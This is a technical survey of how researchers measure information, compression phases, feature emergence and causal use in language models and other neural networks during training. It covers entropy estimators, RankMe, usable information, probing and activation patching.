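The estimator comes from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It replaces bins with a fixed set of random directions. For each layer, the calculation has five steps:

1. Divide each token's representation by its length, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose 100 random directions and calculate the cosine cₖ of the angle between the representation and each of them.
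3. Turn the cosines into 100 probabilities with a softmax, pₖ = exp(cₖ/ε) / Σ exp(cⱼ/ε).
4. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in the sample.
5. Take the entropy of the average and divide it by log 100, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

The entropy of the whole model is the average of its layers' entropies. The temperature ε controls how evenly a representation is spread across the reference directions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so their cosines are close to zero. Conklin and colleagues therefore use a small ε, about 1/√(2d ln 100) for d dimensions. One of their models has 5,120 dimensions, which gives an ε of about 0.0046.

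Mutual information requires labels. Writing T for the representation, as before, and X for the label, they calculate

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ P(x) H(T|X = x)

where H(T|X = x) is the entropy for only those tokens with label x. Ideally X would be all the text up to the current token and Y all the text after it, but most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore use short sequences. For the representation of "cat" in "the cat sat on", the single-token labels are "cat" for the input and "sat" for the output, and the two-token labels are "the cat" and "sat on". They also use sequences of three and four tokens.

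To see what the estimator responds to, suppose two equally common tokens each have one fixed representation in a plane. There are four evenly spaced reference directions instead of 100 random ones, ε is 0.25, and entropies are still measured in bits. The representation always identifies the token, so the true mutual information is 1 bit.

| The two representations | Estimated bits about the token |
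|---|---|
| Opposite directions, along reference directions | 0.96 |
| At right angles, along reference directions | 0.87 |
| 10° apart, one along a reference direction | 0.004 |
| Same direction, one twice as long | 0 |

The estimate is the exact mutual information between the token and a noisy signal, which is one reference direction drawn at random with probabilities pₖ. ε sets a scale, as the bin width and noise level did in earlier estimators, but it is an angle instead of a length.

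### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

Ai2 publishes checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of its OLMo2 family of language models. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, through each checkpoint, using up to 512 tokens of each text.

In the model with 7 billion parameters, the information about the current token and the next token rose together at first. As the loss was levelling off, the information about the current token began to fall, while the information about the next token stayed roughly level. In Bhatia (2026), *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, Conklin recalls seeing this path on the information plane and texting Hosking that they had "a 7". With labels of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the later phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because preceding and following text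 come from the same language, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other.

The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model also expanded, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from what the researchers treat as the limit of optimal compression.

Model size alone does not explain the difference. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, behaved much like the small OLMo2 model. Among the Pythia models, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for its data before it can compress, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained for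 long enough. This explanation fits all the cases, but with so few models it would fit many other outcomes too. Bhatia presents the result as a theoretical account of why models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters perform worse, but the smaller Pythia model's compression is evidence against a fixed threshold of that kind.

The pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model persisted when the researchers used 50 reference directions instead of 100, when they replaced the web pages with texts from two other datasets, and when they gave every label equal weight. They used the same estimator in all these checks, so the results don't show whether a different one would give the same phases.

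As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed critique. Other researchers used the estimator in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), but on networks that solve combinatorial problems, so their work does not test the findings about language models.

### What falls when the labels are tokens

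In the small networks of the previous sections, the label X identified an individual input, and a fall in the estimated information usually meant clustering. A token is a much broader label, because a word like "bank" occurs in thousands of contexts and a language model can represent it differently in each. The estimated information about the token is high if the representations of "bank" all point in one direction, away from those of other words. It falls if they spread out and begin to overlap with the representations of other words.

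Spreading out can lower the estimate even if the layer loses no information about the token. In the small example, suppose each of the two tokens occurs equally often in two contexts. At first the layer ignores the context and the two tokens point in opposite directions, which gives an estimate of 0.96 bits about the token. Later, one token points to 0° or 180° depending on its context, and the other to 90° or 270°. Each combination now has its own direction, so a decoder could still identify the token without error. The entropy of the whole layer has risen from 1.22 bits to its maximum of 2 bits, but the estimated information about the token has fallen to 0.78 bits.

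In a thesis, Conklin found a change of this kind in BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. During about the first 100,000 steps, the representations of different tokens separated into distinct regions. For most of the remaining training, each token's representations spread out and overlapped more with those of other tokens, while two- and three-token sequences became easier to tell apart. Conklin calls this contextualisation. The total entropy of BERT's representations showed no general decline. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, each token's representations also spread out, but total entropy clearly fell, so the representations as a whole gathered into fewer directions.

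The link between binning and clustering therefore carries over only partly. A fall in the total entropy H(T) indicates clustering by direction, but a fall in I(X;T) with tokens as labels may indicate the opposite, that each token's cluster has loosened. We need to look at H(T) and H(T|X) separately to tell which has happened.

The true mutual information would probably not show these phases. If a layer gives every preceding text a distinct representation, as deterministic tanh networks almost always do for their inputs, then that representation determines the current token, and the true I(X;T) equals the entropy of the tokens at every checkpoint. The checkpoints differ in how well the directions separate the tokens.

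Conklin argues in a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, that compression places things with similar roles in prediction close together. The single-token results for OLMo2 give this only limited support. During the compression phase, the directions became less sorted by the current token but no better sorted by the next one, since the information about the next token stayed level.

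The estimator also leaves out the length of each representation. Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is, which would make the omission less serious. Averaging over layers is a bigger limitation for studying information flow, because it hides whether information about the current token declines in every layer or only in the last few, and whether gains in one layer offset losses in another.

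Conklin and colleagues hold the texts constant and treat the result as an estimate for comparing models, not as the true entropy of a model's representations. Conklin tested the estimator in a thesis against known values for normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, and its errors were small. This check is useful, but language-model representations have thousands of dimensions and form clusters, unlike samples from a single normal distribution.

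### Is the line a bound?

Conklin and colleagues measure how well a model compresses by the ratio of output information to input information, I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality. They treat a ratio of 1 as the information bottleneck bound, but acknowledge that this is a simplification and that the true limit may be stricter. They could calculate that limit numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

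A more basic problem is that the line is not a bound for single-token labels. The line comes from the data processing inequality, which requires the representation T to depend on the output Y only through X. That holds if X is all the preceding text, but not if X is only the current token, because T also depends on earlier tokens. Suppose the current word is filler that gives no information about the next word, and the word before it determines the next one. A layer whose directions reflect only the expected next word then has information about the next token and none about the current one, so it lies above the line.

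Rare labels also push the ratio towards 1. If every input label and every output label occurs once in the sample, H(T|X = x) and H(T|Y = y) are each the entropy of a single representation, so the two averages are equal and the ratio is exactly 1 for any model, trained or untrained.

Conklin and colleagues found that models came closer to the line as the labels got longer, and concluded that models compress context more optimally than single tokens. Some of that effect may come from the sparsity of long sequences. The researchers regard their four-token estimates as noisy, but report that the estimates for one to three tokens begin to converge by about 5,000 texts. Sparsity affects the shapes of the training paths less, since every checkpoint of a model uses the same texts and labels.

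### Correlations across 47 models

Conklin and colleagues also measured 75 finished open-weight models and found them all fairly close to the line. They compared the measurements for 47 of these models, from six families, with average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

Another measure, preference information, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which raters preferred, and labels each answer "preferred" or "rejected". A model has more preference information if its representations of preferred and rejected answers point in more distinct directions.

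| Measurement | Rank correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The correlation of 0.52 is notable because the measurements used ordinary web pages and no benchmark questions. But the 47 models aren't independent tests, because models in one family often share training data and methods. A developer with better data could produce models with both higher ratios and higher scores. Families also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the labels. Conklin and colleagues calculated correlations that adjust for the number of parameters, but this doesn't remove the other differences.

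The ratio did not predict every ability. Its correlation with instruction following was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers in their dataset are often more relevant or more correct. A model that can recognise a correct answer would separate the pairs more clearly and also do well on benchmarks, which may explain much of the 0.76.

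Correlations across finished models cannot show that compression during training improves performance. To test that, researchers would have to vary compression while keeping the data, model size and other training conditions as similar as possible. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave those tests to future work. In Nothnagel and Geiger's 375 binary networks, the sign of the correlation between compression and accuracy depended on the network and the data, which is a reason for caution.

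### Phases in the spread of variance

Another way to follow a model through pretraining is to ask how many directions its representations use. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, sent 15,000 texts through checkpoints of OLMo2 and Pythia and recorded the last layer's representation of the last token in each text. They found the directions along which these representations vary and calculated the share pᵢ of the variance along each one. Their main measure, RankMe, is an effective number of dimensions:

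RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If two directions share the variance equally, RankMe is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.38.

Li and colleagues found three phases of pretraining. While the learning rate was still rising at the start of training, the representations collapsed onto a few directions, and early checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model produced repetitive text. The effective number of dimensions then grew two- or threefold. The Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data most closely late in this expansion. Variance concentrated in the dominant directions again in the last phase, when most of the improvement on factual questions occurred. The phases were not visible in the loss, which fell almost steadily throughout.

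To look for a cause, the researchers studied a linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The late compression occurred when some tokens were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. It disappeared when the researchers removed either condition or used squared error instead of cross-entropy. The model separated the common tokens first. It later had to fit the rare ones into directions already in use, and gradient descent strengthens a direction in proportion to its existing strength. The equations contain no gradient noise, so this mechanism differs from the one Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed. It has not yet been shown to operate in full transformers.

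Weaker directions can remain useful even when the effective number of dimensions falls. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test dropped from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%, so the model did not need the ten for this test.

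Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model, accuracy on the science test tended to be higher when RankMe was lower, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.89. Both quantities change during training, so a strong correlation would be likely even if neither affected the other. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

### When features appear

RankMe gives a number of dimensions but doesn't identify what they represent. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked individual features, which are patterns that a model represents as directions in its activations. They studied one middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, across 32 checkpoints.

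Their tool, a crosscoder, approximates the activations at checkpoint s as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations at s ≈ Σ fᵢ × dᵢ(s) + constant

The strength fᵢ depends on the text but is the same for all checkpoints, while each checkpoint has its own vector dᵢ(s). Training the crosscoder penalises long vectors, so dᵢ(s) shrinks towards zero at checkpoints that lack the feature. Its length therefore shows when the feature appears. Because the checkpoints share fᵢ, a direction that gradually comes to respond to different texts may show up as one feature fading and another emerging.

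Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Feature directions also changed sharply at that point, with those before and after almost at right angles. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence or respond to the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The loss was already falling fast before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that the models were then learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other. They call this a statistical learning phase and the rest of training a feature learning phase, and describe the division as consistent with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's fitting and compression phases.

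That comparison is loose because new features accumulate in the later phase. Ge and colleagues also estimated the total share of the activation space that the features take up. This share fell at first and then rose around the turning point, the reverse of an expansion followed by a compression.

Other work on Pythia supports the early turning point. According to *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), features in two of the smaller models emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training (1,430 steps) than afterwards. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that later in training, features shift from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs, even after accuracy has levelled off. This shift fits the contextualisation in Conklin's thesis better than a simple loss of information.

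### Where the phases agree

The accounts agree most about the start of training. Li and colleagues found a quick collapse followed by an expansion, and Conklin's thesis reports the same pattern in the entropy of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Ge and colleagues found that the total share of the space their features occupy also fell and then rose. Such different methods are unlikely to produce the same early reorganisation by accident.

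They agree less about the rest of training, even for the same models.

| Model | Conklin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | Expands, then compresses | Expands, then compresses, with possible further cycles |
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | Expands, then oscillates away from the line | Expands, then compresses |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Still expanding late in training | Expands, then compresses |

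The entry for the small OLMo2 model is uncertain because Li and colleagues describe the three phases in this model but elsewhere say its RankMe increases with longer pretraining. The disagreement about Pythia is clearer. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a third pattern, repeated cycles during pretraining in which the updates that improve prediction alternately raise and lower another measure of the representations' entropy.

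These results need not contradict one another, because the methods measure different properties. Conklin and colleagues use every token and layer, ignore vector length, and measure how well directions separate the labels. Li and colleagues' main results use only the last layer and one token per text, take vector length into account, and use no labels. Li and colleagues also subtract the average representation before measuring, so if training added the same long vector to every representation, RankMe would not change. But the representations would then all point in nearly the same direction, so the soft entropy and the estimated information about the tokens would both drop close to their minimums.

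## What later layers can decode and what they use

Soft entropy and RankMe describe how a layer arranges its representations. They do not show whether later layers can decode a particular fact from that arrangement, or whether they use that fact. Researchers study whether a fact can be decoded by training decoders on the layer's activations, and whether it is used by changing those activations and measuring the effect on the output.

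### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues replace this observer with a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder f turns a representation t into a probability for every possible value of the target Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve:

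H_V(Y|T) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y|t) for f in V

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without access to T. The difference between the two is the usable information:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

The family of decoders has to include some that ignore T, so usable information can't be negative. If the family includes every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

In the four-input example from the first section, the input −1, 0, 1 or 2 determines whether the number is odd or even. Suppose that each permitted decoder splits the number line at one threshold and gives a fixed probability of "odd" on each side. The best choice is to split off one end. With a threshold between −1 and 0, the number below it is certainly odd. Of the three numbers above it, one is odd and two are even, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty three quarters of the time. The average is 0.69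 bits, so the usable information is only 0.31 bits. But three ReLU neurons and an output neuron can compute

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

which is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four inputs. From this output, a single threshold extracts the full bit. The Shannon information was 1 bit before the calculation and is 1 bit after it.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used public-key method, so the encrypted and original texts have the same Shannon information about, say, the topic. A language classifier can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text, but after decryption it can identify the topic. Decryption creates usable information because it performs a computation that no decoder in the family can perform. Earlier layers of a network can make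 information usable for later layers in the same way.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information in a wide layer. For noisy tanh layers, the error bound of Goldfeld and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For many restricted families of decoders, the bound of Xu and colleagues shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N samples. For linear decoders with small weights, and representations and targets of length 1 or less, about 100,000 samples guarantee an error below 0.1 nats with 90% probability, regardless of the number of neurons.

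### Information that comes and goes during training

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) tracked this quantity from epoch to epoch. Their decoder was a small neural network, which they scored on held-out examples.

Their first task came from neuroscience. A network received the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It had to choose the side whose target matched the dominant colour. The targets swapped colours at random, so the correct side gives no information about the dominant colour. The network needs the colour to find the side, but can then discard it. After training, the last layer of a ReLU network with layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons had about 1 bit of usable information about the side and none about the colour.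 When the researchers trained networks to report the colour for 20 epochs before training them to report the side, some colour information stayed in the last layer. Longer training on colour left more colour information there and led to worse results on new examples.

Kleinman and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to report only whether an image's class number was odd or even, which takes 1 bit. Telling all ten classes apart takes 3.32 bits. Early in training, the usable information about the ten classes in the last hidden layer rose well above 1 bit. Around epoch 100 it fell until only the odd-even distinction remained.

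This resembles the phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed, and the measurement does not use bins. But the fall occurred only with batches of 128 images or fewer, and with initial learning rates of 0.05 and above but not with 0.01. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, so those networks may simply have had less training. On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 groups, a network trained on the groups ended with little extra information about the classes, but that information did not visibly rise and fall. Training first on all 100 classes for 20 epochs raised the network's final accuracy on the groups from 83.5% to 85.6%. Extra detail helped here, unlike in the checkerboard task, perhaps because the class of an image determines its group.

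A fall in usable information shows that a small decoder can no longer extract the classes. They may still be present in a form that it cannot decode.

### How much of its input a layer passes on

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* examines one step at a time: how much of a convolutional layer's own input can a decoder rebuild from the layer's output? The researchers sampled the small patches that a layer's filters process, passed them through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct them. They define recoverability as

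R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one pixel. The number of directions in which the input patches vary, relative to the number of output channels, predicted recoverability better than depth alone. Four layers of ResNet-50 had identical dimensions but recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The layer at 0.85 had the patches that varied in the fewest directions.

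The researchers also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, while keeping the patches from the trained layers below. Depending on the network, the trained weights gave an average R² between 0.103 lower and 0.039 higher than the random ones. It was lower in 10 of 13 networks. A small net difference can result from larger effects that cancel. Copying only the singular vectors of the trained weights (the patterns they respond to and produce) onto random weights raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying only their singular values, which set the strength of each pattern, lowered it in all 13. The study compares random weights only with finished ones, not with checkpoints from training, so it doesn't show when these effects arose.

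R² also gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most. A layer could lose a faint detail that decides the class and still have an R² close to 1.

### The choice of decoder

A probe is a small decoder trained to predict a variable from a layer's activations, and its results depend on its capacity. According to the recoverability study, researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so a high score mostly reflects the representation. But a weak probe can miss information that a stronger one would find.

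The study's own decoders show both risks. Before testing wider decoders, the researchers required R² to change by less than 0.01 between the two widest decoders in at least 80% of cases. The change was that small in only 63% of cases, so in many layers an even wider decoder would probably recover more. When they shuffled the targets to remove any real relationship, the widest decoders still had an average R² of 0.124. The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable, keeping its sign in 18 of 20 cases.

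Similarity between networks also depends on the decoder. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) calls two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the target to what the other provides, and representationally similar if neither adds information about the input. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task that the input determines, but the reverse is not true. For example, the hidden layers of networks A and B from the section on equal functions are functionally similar because both hold the target, x₁, but they are not representationally similar because only B's layer also holds x₂.

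Researchers test functional similarity by stitching, which means training a map from one network's hidden layer into the upper part of another network and measuring how well the combination performs. Almudévar and Ortega prove that success in one direction is not enough to show similarity, because a layer's output can always be computed from its input, but its input often can't be recovered from its output. They also show that the result depends on which maps are allowed. For example, networks B and C are the same under SVCCA but count as different if the map must be a rotation.

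In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate the activity behind two of them, so that removing one part would damage only one task. In a tanh network, their separation score was 0.00 when they removed whole neurons chosen by their activity, 0.37 after a learned rotation of the activations, and 0.47 after a more general linear map. The two tasks used largely separate directions, but those directions did not line up with individual neurons.

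### Information that the network does not use

In network B, a probe can decode x₂ perfectly, but the output weight on that neuron is zero, so removing x₂ would not change the output. Barez and colleagues list this as one reason why an accurate probe does not show that a network uses what the probe finds. The probe may also rely on something merely correlated with the variable, as word frequency is with part of speech. And a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

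*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that correspond to objects changed the answer, although probes could decode little about the count from them. Those activations may carry intermediate results that become a count only later. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the object activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

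*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports two further mismatches in models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single direction worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but changing the activations along that direction mattered far more at layer 5 than at any other layer. The probe therefore narrowed the search but did not identify layer 5. In BAGEL, a probe worked only in certain layers, and changing the activations along its direction had no effect even in those layers.

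One remedy is to combine evidence from probes with evidence about what affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation pattern using a few entries from a large dictionary. It ranks the features by their weight in a probe, then separately by how sensitive the output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer much more often than removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe list.

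### Following a message through the connections

Probes measure information at one place. To trace the route it takes, researchers need a rule for deciding which connections carry a given message. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) develops such a rule, mainly for neuroscience, but it also applies to artificial networks.

Venkatesh and colleagues show that a connection can carry information about a message M even if its signal, taken alone, is independent of M. Suppose M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a node draws a random bit Z, independent of M. One connection carries Z, and another carries M XOR Z, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Each signal alone is independent of M, but the two together determine it.

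| M | Z | M XOR Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of Z, and whatever the value of M XOR Z. Each connection alone therefore has 0 bits of information about M. A node that receives both signals can XOR them to recover M exactly, so together they have 1 bit. Under the obvious rule of checking each connection separately, the message would disappear from the system and then reappear at the next node.

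Venkatesh and colleagues require a definition to rule this out: if no connection carries the message at one step, none can carry it later. Their solution is to look at each connection in the context of others. A connection E carries information about M if there is some set S of other connections at the same step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; signal on E | signals on S) > 0

Here, M XOR Z has 1 bit of information about M given Z. The definition has to allow conditioning on any set S of other connections. Conditioning on only one fails if the signals are M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, because recovering M takes all three. It also fails to condition on all the others if two connections carry copies of M XOR Z, because each copy is redundant given the other. With the full definition, the researchers prove that an unbroken path leads from the input to any output that depends on M.

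Under this definition, the connection with Z also counts as carrying the message, even though the node that drew Z never had access to M. Z and M XOR Z play interchangeable roles in the table, so no one can tell from the signals at this step which of them came from M. Checking every set also takes a lot of computation, because with 20 connections there are 524,288 sets of other connections to consider for each one.

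The same difficulty arises with probes. A logistic probe, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid, extracts 0 bits about M even when given both signals, but a probe with a hidden layer can extract the full bit.

### Does the measured flow predict what matters?

The definition relies on observation alone. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested whether it predicts the effect of removing connections. They scored each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by the largest conditional information of the neuron it comes from, taken over all sets of other neurons in that neuron's layer.

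Exact Shannon information would be of little use in a deterministic network, where a single neuron's activation can be enough to identify the input. The researchers instead trained classifiers to predict the message from the activations, so they measured something close to usable information. By Fano's inequality, 90% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no message means the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

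The researchers tracked the flow of information about both the correct label and a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, that should not influence the decision. In 100 small networks trained on artificial data, removing connections with a larger flow tended to affect accuracy or bias more, although the flow explained only a modest part of the variation. Gradually weakening the neurons and connections with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Results on US census data were similar. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers of six neurons, however, the flow on a connection poorly predicted the effect of removing it. The researchers suggest that a single connection rarely matters much in a network of that size.

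They also describe two cases in which the prediction must fail. A neuron can carry a large flow but have outgoing weights of zero. A neuron can also matter without carrying the message M. Suppose the output is ReLU(M + W), where W is independent of M and is either 0 or −2. The output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. W acts as a gate, so removing it lets M through every time, although W has no information about M.

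### Activation patching

Researchers who want to know what a network uses therefore have to intervene. The standard method for language models is activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a run on another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

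1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value.
3. Let the later layers compute the rest as usual.
4. Compare the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the two ordinary runs.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Suppose the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one component changes this score difference to 0, that component accounts for half the gap between the two prompts when patched alone.

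The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark, so the experiment finds components that deal with the landmark. With an Italian prompt about the Colosseum, it would instead find components that deal with language. The experiment misses components that treat both prompts alike, even if they are important.

The direction of patching also affects what it tests. Noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run to test which components are necessary, while denoising puts normal activations into an altered run to test which are sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two methods using a component C that depends on A and B.

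| Circuit | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| C needs only one of them | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

In each case, one of the two methods would miss both A and B. Another version, path patching, sends the changed activation to only one chosen later component. This can show whether A affects the output directly or through B.

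### Where patching goes wrong

Components can compensate for one another. Researchers often study this with unfinished sentences about two people. One mentions John and Mary going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When researchers disable one, previously inactive backup heads partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally adds 1 to the score would appear to add only 0.3.

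Patching can also create activations that never occur naturally. Suppose that a layer's natural representations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with almost any shape and reports unnatural activations with three common methods. Some are harmless because later layers ignore the unusual part. Others may switch on a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

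To test whether such cases can be detected, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

Measuring how far a patched activation lies from its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify wrong-mechanism successes. On sentences that call for "he" or "she", this measure ranked them above genuine successes only 21% to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a better test, Liu and Chen forced every later neuron to stay within its normal range and measured how much of the answer disappeared. This ranked the cases correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons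 out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it ranked them correctly 39% to 70% of the time on the three larger models, and refinements helped in only some of those models.

The risk is greatest when researchers use training to search for an effective intervention, a problem similar to that of a probe with too much capacity. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses training to find directions in a layer whose values can be swapped between prompts to change the answer. When planted pathways of the more visible kind were present, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mostly through them.

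In GPT-2 and Pythia without planted pathways, the same test found such cases in at most 0.8% of successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes in one task were suspicious, but only when Liu and Chen had excluded the directions that normally carry the signal. These results are reassuring for ordinary patching in GPT-2 and Pythia, although the test can miss pathways whose neurons all stay in range.

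Even with natural activations, patching one component at a time can miss an interaction. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B. As a simple case, let both have the value 0 on the normal prompt, and let B copy A unless someone patches it. Compare two possible rules for the output:

y = b

y = b + a(b − a)

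If a researcher patches A, B copies it, so b − a is 0. If the researcher patches B alone, a is 0. The extra term is 0 in both cases, so these experiments can't distinguish the two rules. Setting a to 1 and b to 2 does distinguish them, because the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 3.

Patching one component at a time leaves more possible output rules undetected as the number of components grows. If every connection is affine and the output rule can be any polynomial up to degree 3, this method misses 30% of the dimensions of possible rules for two components and 71.4% for five. The problem is less extreme in real models. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, one-at-a-time patching never missed interactions of this kind completely. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the connection predicts was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers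 patched both places.

Kadu and colleagues therefore test directly whether B's effect stays the same after a change in A:

[y(a₁, b₁) − y(a₁, b₀)] − [y(a₀, b₁) − y(a₀, b₀)]

Here a₀ and b₀ are the normal values, and a₁ and b₁ are the patched ones. On one connection between heads in the GPT-2 name circuit, the change was 2.62% of the typical effect in the median run. The researchers repeated the test on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, and again found small changes. The simpler description held up there, but they call the result exploratory, and their comparison with other heads remains unresolved.

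### Circuits across checkpoints

Researchers patch many components to assemble a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. They nearly always study finished models, but in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, including the one with John and Mary, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used a gradient-based approximation to find the circuits and path patching to check the main heads.

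The relevant attention heads appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion. The models learned the name task at about the same time or slightly later, which suggests that these heads made it possible.

The heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences such as days of the week, but lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance remained stable throughout, possibly because heads compensated for one another, as they do when they complicate patching. Tigges and colleagues did not test this explanation.

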